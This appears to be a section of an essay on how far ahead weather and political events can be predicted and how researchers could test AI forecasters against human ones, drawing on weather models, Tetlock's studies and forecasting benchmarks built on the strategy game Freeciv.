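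Weather forecasts have moved steadily towards the limit of predictability. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that they have improved by about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. The improvement came from satellites, faster computers, better models, and better ways of combining observations to estimate the current weather, with no single invention producing most of it.

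Zhang and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), estimated that making the errors in the starting conditions ten times smaller would extend useful forecasts by up to five days, from about ten days ahead at the time. That is a large improvement, which would take fifty years at a rate of one day per decade, but forecasts would still fall far short of a season ahead.

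Newer AI weather models learn from about forty years of past weather instead of calculating the physics. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures. Its successor GenCast, which gives probabilities up to 15 days ahead, beat the centre's probability forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures. In February 2025, the centre began running its own AI model alongside the physics-based one.

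Within a few years, AI outperformed a method that experts had been improving for decades, but the gain was modest. None of these models extended useful day-by-day forecasts far beyond two weeks, and they all still relied on the older systems for a good picture of today's weather. This looks more like Alexander's cautious comparison than his chess one, and weather forecasting has far better data than geopolitics will ever have.

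The limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted may be less certain than it seemed. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability With a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Vonich and Hakim searched for the starting conditions that would have made GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 most accurate. With these conditions, the error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

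Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the researchers found the starting conditions by looking at the weather that followed. Some of the changes to those conditions may also have made up for faults in GraphCast instead of describing the atmosphere more accurately. When the researchers gave the same starting conditions to another learned model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, with the largest reduction at four days.

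Another reason for caution is that a learned model tested by Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, didn't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors that physics-based models show. That growth causes the limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted, so a model that lacks it would imply there is no limit, and can't be used to show that the limit is wrong. Vonich and Hakim's result is a reason to look again at the two-week figure, but not yet to abandon it.

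We can't use any of this to estimate how predictable elections or wars could be. Weather researchers can estimate the limit for weather because they have equations for the atmosphere and new results to check every day. Political scientists have no model of a country that they could run twice, with one voter changed, to see how far the results diverged. If they built one, nobody would know whether small differences grew as fast in the model as they do in a real country.

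### How accuracy falls with time

People who study political forecasting can look at how quickly accuracy falls as the horizon gets longer. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts over about two decades. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner report that the experts beat chance most easily when forecasting one year ahead, and did hardly better than random guessing three to five years ahead.

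The horizon at which a forecaster's accuracy runs out depends on the forecaster as well as on the events. Tetlock's figure of about five years for politics measures how far the experts he studied could see, so it does not establish a limit on political forecasting like the two-week limit for weather. Superforecasters can see several times further than regular forecasters. Weather forecasts have also gained a day of range per decade, although the atmosphere has not become more orderly.

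How fast accuracy declines also depends on the subject. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage even in shorter-range forecasts.

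The result for nuclear weapons makes sense, because a weapons programme takes many years and leaves signs that a specialist can recognise. It shows that some of the distant future was predictable and that some people could predict it better than others, which gives some reason to think that a machine that could read everything ever published on the subject might predict it well too. The result for borders is harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody in 1988 could have known which borders would change, or perhaps the evidence existed and the specialists overlooked it.

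## Tests that could settle the question

Researchers could settle parts of the dispute over machine forecasting by tracking AI's accuracy past the human level and testing whether people can still improve its forecasts. These tests could give results much sooner than forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons, which experts had to wait up to 25 years to check.

### Accuracy after parity

One test is to keep the contests running, with the people working without AI. Any lead that AI gains over trained people should stay close to zero if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but will probably keep growing for some time if Alexander is right. A large and growing lead would refute the claim of a low ceiling, at least for the kinds of question in the contests.

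A plateau in forecasting accuracy would be harder to interpret. It could mean that forecasts can't get much better, or only that AI developers had stopped making progress. To tell which, researchers could check whether the same models were still improving at mathematics or scientific research. If they were, and several separately built systems kept arriving at nearly the same forecasts, a limit on forecasting would be the more likely explanation. Even then, it would only be a limit on what anyone can predict from the information those systems collect.

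If AI does pull ahead, researchers will also need a new baseline for its scores. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a score depends on how hard the questions are, so we can only compare forecasters with one another. A panel of superforecasters who answered new questions every year would be a more reliable baseline than an old AI system entered unchanged in every season. The old system's training data would get more out of date each time, so it would probably get worse and make newer systems look better than they are.

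Researchers can save a computer game and replay it from the same position many times, which they can't do with real events. This lets them estimate the irreducible error directly. In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. They gave eleven language models written reports on games in progress and asked what would happen next. They also tested an aided system, which was one of the models with tools and a manual based on the game's rules and on hundreds of other games. The ceiling is their estimate of how well a forecaster would do if it knew everything about the game except future random events.

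These are some of the scores, where 0 means no better than a simple baseline (the scales differ between rows, and the best unaided model isn't the same one in every row):

| Task | Best unaided model | Aided system | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting quantities, such as a civilisation's wealth | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Working out hidden rules of the game world | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
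| Predicting the direction of a change's effect | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Predicting the size of a change's effect | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.39 |

Over all the tasks, the best unaided model got 29% of the way to the ceiling and the aided system got 51%. Both worked from the same reports, so the unaided models had room to improve. On forecasts of quantities, the closest thing here to a contest question, the manual and tools raised the aided model's score from 0.27 to 0.37, which only matched the best unaided model. Part of the remaining gap comes from facts that weren't in the reports. A game also has fixed rules, so we can't assume that political forecasting has the same room for improvement.

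### How many questions a test needs

Small differences in accuracy take a very large number of questions to detect. In FutureEval's spring season, the 95% confidence interval for the bot team's score was about 3.6 points either side, from 99 questions. That implies a standard error of about 1.8 points, and multiplying by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points for a single question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points, a contest needs about

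n = (2.8 × standard deviation / d)²

questions, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. For a difference of one point, this comes to roughly 2,600.

At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take almost nine years. If the Pros answered all of the roughly 300 questions that the bots get each season, it would take about three. Both estimates are probably too low, since several questions may depend on the same war or election. One season of 99 questions can reliably detect only a difference of about five points or more, so FutureEval can find a big lead quickly but can't tell a very small lead from none.

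Testing on past questions avoids the wait for events to happen. FutureSearch's *BTF-2 dataset release* contains 1,417 yes/no questions about events in late 2025, enough to detect a difference of about 1.4 points if scores varied as much as in FutureEval. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a similar benchmark in which AI agents do their research in a frozen copy of the web, which keeps later articles out of their searches but not necessarily out of their training data. Metaculus doesn't accept tests on past questions as proof that a bot equals a superforecaster; it wants live results. People also can't compete fairly on questions about last autumn, because they remember what happened.

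### Adding people's forecasts to the machine's

The human-access claim needs a different test, which researchers could run as follows:

1. The machine forecasts new questions without seeing market prices or anyone else's predictions.
2. People forecast the same questions without using AI.
3. Researchers combine the two forecasts, using weights that worked best on earlier questions.
4. They compare the combined forecast's error with the machine's.
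5. They repeat the whole exercise with each new generation of AI.

If people have knowledge that machines can't get, combining human and machine forecasts should keep beating the machine alone as AI improves, but if people are only making up for the machine's mistakes, that advantage should shrink towards zero. De Neufville would presumably expect it to shrink, since he thinks thorough analysis can replace much of human judgement.

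If adding a human forecast to an AI's improved accuracy in a single year, that wouldn't prove much, because averaging any two noisy forecasts reduces noise. Researchers should therefore also measure the gain from adding a second, equally accurate AI forecast. If the human forecast helps more, that is better evidence that people know something the machines miss, though people may just make different mistakes.

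This test also needs many questions. Suppose the machine forecasts 50% every time, and people's forecasts correctly move this to 57% or 43%. On FutureEval's scale, the combined forecast gains an average of about one point per question, with a standard deviation of about 14 points. Detecting this gain takes around 1,600 questions. Researchers could also look for private information in the same data by swapping human forecasts between similar cases.

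If superforecasters added nothing to the machine's forecasts, that would be evidence against the idea that they have a special kind of judgement. It would be much weaker evidence about people with local knowledge, because superforecasters rely mostly on the same public sources as the machine.

### People on the spot

Researchers could test whether visiting a place improves forecasts by using several hundred local council elections whose results all come in on the same night. They would choose at random which forecasters spend a weekend in each district. The others would stay at home with the polls, past results and local news. The choice should be random because people who volunteer to visit may already know more about politics.

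The machine would then forecast each election three times, first from the documents alone, then with the visitors' notes added, and finally with the visitors' probabilities added as well. If the notes improve its forecasts as much as a visit improves people's, the visitors' advantage came from information they could write down. If the notes don't help but the probabilities do, the visitors probably have tacit knowledge. If neither helps, there is no sign that the visits produced anything the machine could use.

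The notes might also fail to improve the machine's forecasts because the machine reads them badly. To check this, researchers could give the notes to some of the people who stayed at home. If those people's forecasts improve and the machine's don't, the notes contain useful information that the machine isn't using.

Some researchers have begun to separate the effects of information and judgement. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, the paper that accompanies BTF-2, examines whether the best AI agent leads because of its research or its judgement. BTF-2 supplies enough background on each question for forecasters to answer without using the web, so they can all work from the same evidence. In ordinary contests, forecasters work from different evidence. The start-up Mantic, for example, gives its AI specialised datasets from behind paywalls, according to the Hindustan Times.

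The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried giving people and machines identical evidence. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) had ten members of the public read the same kind of report from the strategy game Freeciv as the language models and answer 24 questions. Their pooled forecasts had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The format works, but a useful comparison would need skilled forecasters who had time to learn the game.

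### Hunches against reasoned forecasts

If tacit knowledge shows up as a feeling, immediate guesses might improve the machine's forecasts more than careful estimates would. Researchers could ask half of a group for a probability within ten seconds and give the rest an hour to think, then combine each set of answers with the machine's forecasts and compare the accuracy of the results. Separate groups are better than asking the same people twice, because people who have already given a number tend to stay close to it.

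The test should measure how much each set improves the machine's forecasts, not how accurate the set is alone. People who reason carefully from the polls may only repeat information the machine already has, while a weak hunch like the canvasser's can still reduce the machine's error.

Defenders of intuition should predict that hunches will help more than reasoned forecasts, at least when they come from people with long practice and quick feedback, such as fire commanders. If hunches add nothing even for these people, it would be hard to argue that gut feeling gives people special access to the future. If only the reasoned forecasts help, people are contributing facts or arguments that a better machine might find without them.

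### If this policy passes, what follows?

Governments mostly want conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they do something. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of the Forecasting Research Institute's plans, the AI systems that did badly on conditional questions about a year earlier didn't seem to fully understand the idea. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump to the level of ordinary forecasts, and they planned to have a better measure within months. The company Cassi replied that it is confident in its own conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, Astral Codex Ten reports in *Open Thread 461*.

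Testing conditional forecasts takes many questions because we can score a forecast only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, a contest needs about 13,000 questions to get 2,600 that can be scored.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show whether one event causes another. Suppose the economy is bad half the time. The opposition wins 70% of elections in a bad economy and 40% in a good one. Whoever wins, a bad economy has an 80% chance of still being bad a year later, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The chance of a bad economy next year is then 58% if the opposition wins and 40% if it loses. Both figures are correct, but the election result has no effect on the economy.

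A forecaster can correct for this by comparing cases in which the economy started out the same. Real questions involve many such factors, and ten yes/no factors give 1,024 combinations. Astral Codex Ten notes that no person would make a forecast for every combination, but a machine could. At least one company does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method would still give the wrong answer if it left out an important factor.

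Researchers can test causal forecasts directly in a game. Lee and colleagues copied saved Freeciv games, changed a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and played on. Knowing about the change brought the average forecast of all nine models closer to what happened in the altered game. But in a separate check, including the change of government in the questions raised Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score from about 0.17 to 0.36, a worse score than always answering 50% would get. Including an empty condition made almost no difference. The researchers call these experiments demonstrations, and they are too small to settle much.

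Li and colleagues tried a wider range of changes. Most of the eleven models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but in the main setting all of them would have made smaller errors about its size by assuming no effect. They also changed their forecasts about as much after edits that should have made little difference as after other edits. Of the four models that advised an AI player, Kimi K3 was the best at ordinary forecasts, but its advice seemed to help less than that of Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

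Neither study shows whether skilled people would do better. Superforecasters could take the same tests, and researchers could also use real policy trials. For example, a city with too few places on a training scheme might choose applicants by lottery. Forecasters could predict how much winning a place raises an applicant's chance of having a job a year later. This is a causal forecast, and researchers could check it by comparing the winners with the losers. The method can't test forecasts about decisions such as whether to start a war, because no government will make them by lottery.

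### Rare and extreme events

Higher contest scores could hide worse forecasts of extreme events. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models of varying general ability to forecast quantities in the strategy game Freeciv. More capable models were more accurate when forecasting 30 turns ahead (rank correlation 0.67) but less accurate at 210 turns (−0.42, 95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02).

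The more capable models detected rapid growth and projected it forward, so they made larger errors when it stopped. The same thing happened with simulated epidemics, but not with series that grew steadily before a similar fall. It also happened with real measles outbreaks in the United States from 1928 to 1962. Claude Opus 4.6's output mentioned that a currency reform might end hyperinflation in Brazil, but its central estimate still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

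The problem did not show up in yes/no scoring, and the more capable models did better on yes/no questions in the game. If a question asks whether there will be more than 1,000 cases, predictions of 2,000 and 2 million score almost the same. Contests that track AI after it reaches parity with people should therefore also ask for a range of values, as the Forecasting Research Institute planned to do from autumn 2026. Most of the real-world tests gave models only a list of numbers, and naming the country and starting date reversed the result for COVID-19. An AI forecaster that researches past epidemics may avoid the mistake.

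Very unlikely events need a different approach. Distinguishing a 0.5% chance from a 1% chance takes roughly 2,000 comparable events, and some disasters can happen only once. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI systems forecast increasingly severe AI-caused disasters, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The systems give the most severe disaster a less than 0.5% chance of happening by 2030.

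Researchers can check forecasts of smaller disasters, and a system that gets those badly wrong deserves less trust about larger ones. But success with smaller disasters is only weak evidence that a system can forecast the largest, because a disaster that kills a billion people may have different causes from one that kills a thousand. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object that such probabilities don't come from a validated model or method. Checking forecasts of smaller disasters could test part of a method, but it can't validate the method for the largest ones.

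### Forecasts for the 2040s

For long-range forecasts, researchers can at least look for contradictions now. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) takes questions from ForecastBench and asks language models for the probability of an event, of its opposite, of the same event with a different threshold, and of the same event in other words. Conditional forecasts allow another check. Suppose a machine gives a treaty a 60% chance, and puts the chance of war by 2045 at 5% with the treaty and 20% without it. The overall chance of war should then be

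0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

If the machine's direct forecast is 25% but its other answers imply a different figure, at least one answer is wrong and the machine has room to improve. We can check this without waiting until 2045. But a machine that wildly exaggerates the risk of war in all its answers can pass the same check, so passing doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate.

Researchers could also follow hundreds of long-range forecasts for a few years and check whether they drift in a predictable direction. They shouldn't, because if a machine can already predict that its 20% estimate will rise to 30% in two years, the estimate should be 30% now. Forecasts of AI progress have been too low year after year and might well fail this test. Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that these errors may amount to one big mistake, since different AI abilities tend to improve together. A few hundred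 forecasts about AI might therefore provide little more evidence than one.

Shorter-term indicators can also help. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* recommends conditional forecasts for very long-range questions, where markets can't settle on a good estimate. For example, a forecaster might give a country a 30% chance of building a uranium enrichment plant by 2030. She might put its chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by 2050 at 24% if it builds the plant and 4% if it doesn't, which makes 10% overall. In 2031 we can score her forecast about the plant, but not her estimate of how the plant affects the chance of weapons. She may be good at predicting construction but wrong about what it leads to.

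Predicting long-range accuracy from a short-term record is risky for a similar reason. The models in Lee and colleagues' study had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.205 at 30 turns, 0.287 at 150 and 0.264 at 210. Nobody could have predicted that pattern from the first few points. The results on rapid growth are a stronger warning, because the models that were best at short range were often the worst at long range.

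Astral Codex Ten's ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and ask it to forecast what came next. The Ranke-4B models, trained only on old texts, could make 25-year forecasts that researchers could score the same day. But they are so small that their failures would be weak evidence about current models.

### A machine that doesn't exist yet

If AI scores stayed flat for five years and people's hunches kept improving the machine's forecasts, a superintelligence might still do much better, because the fault could lie in the systems people had built so far. If AI easily beat every superforecaster and people had nothing to add, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be wrong, but we still wouldn't know how much further a superintelligence could go.

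To set an upper limit on a superintelligence's forecasting accuracy in advance, researchers would have to measure how unpredictable the events themselves are, as they do for weather. But they can't rerun an election from the same starting conditions. A superintelligence might also collect information that no forecasting contest has ever supplied, and nobody can test the value of that information before it is collected.
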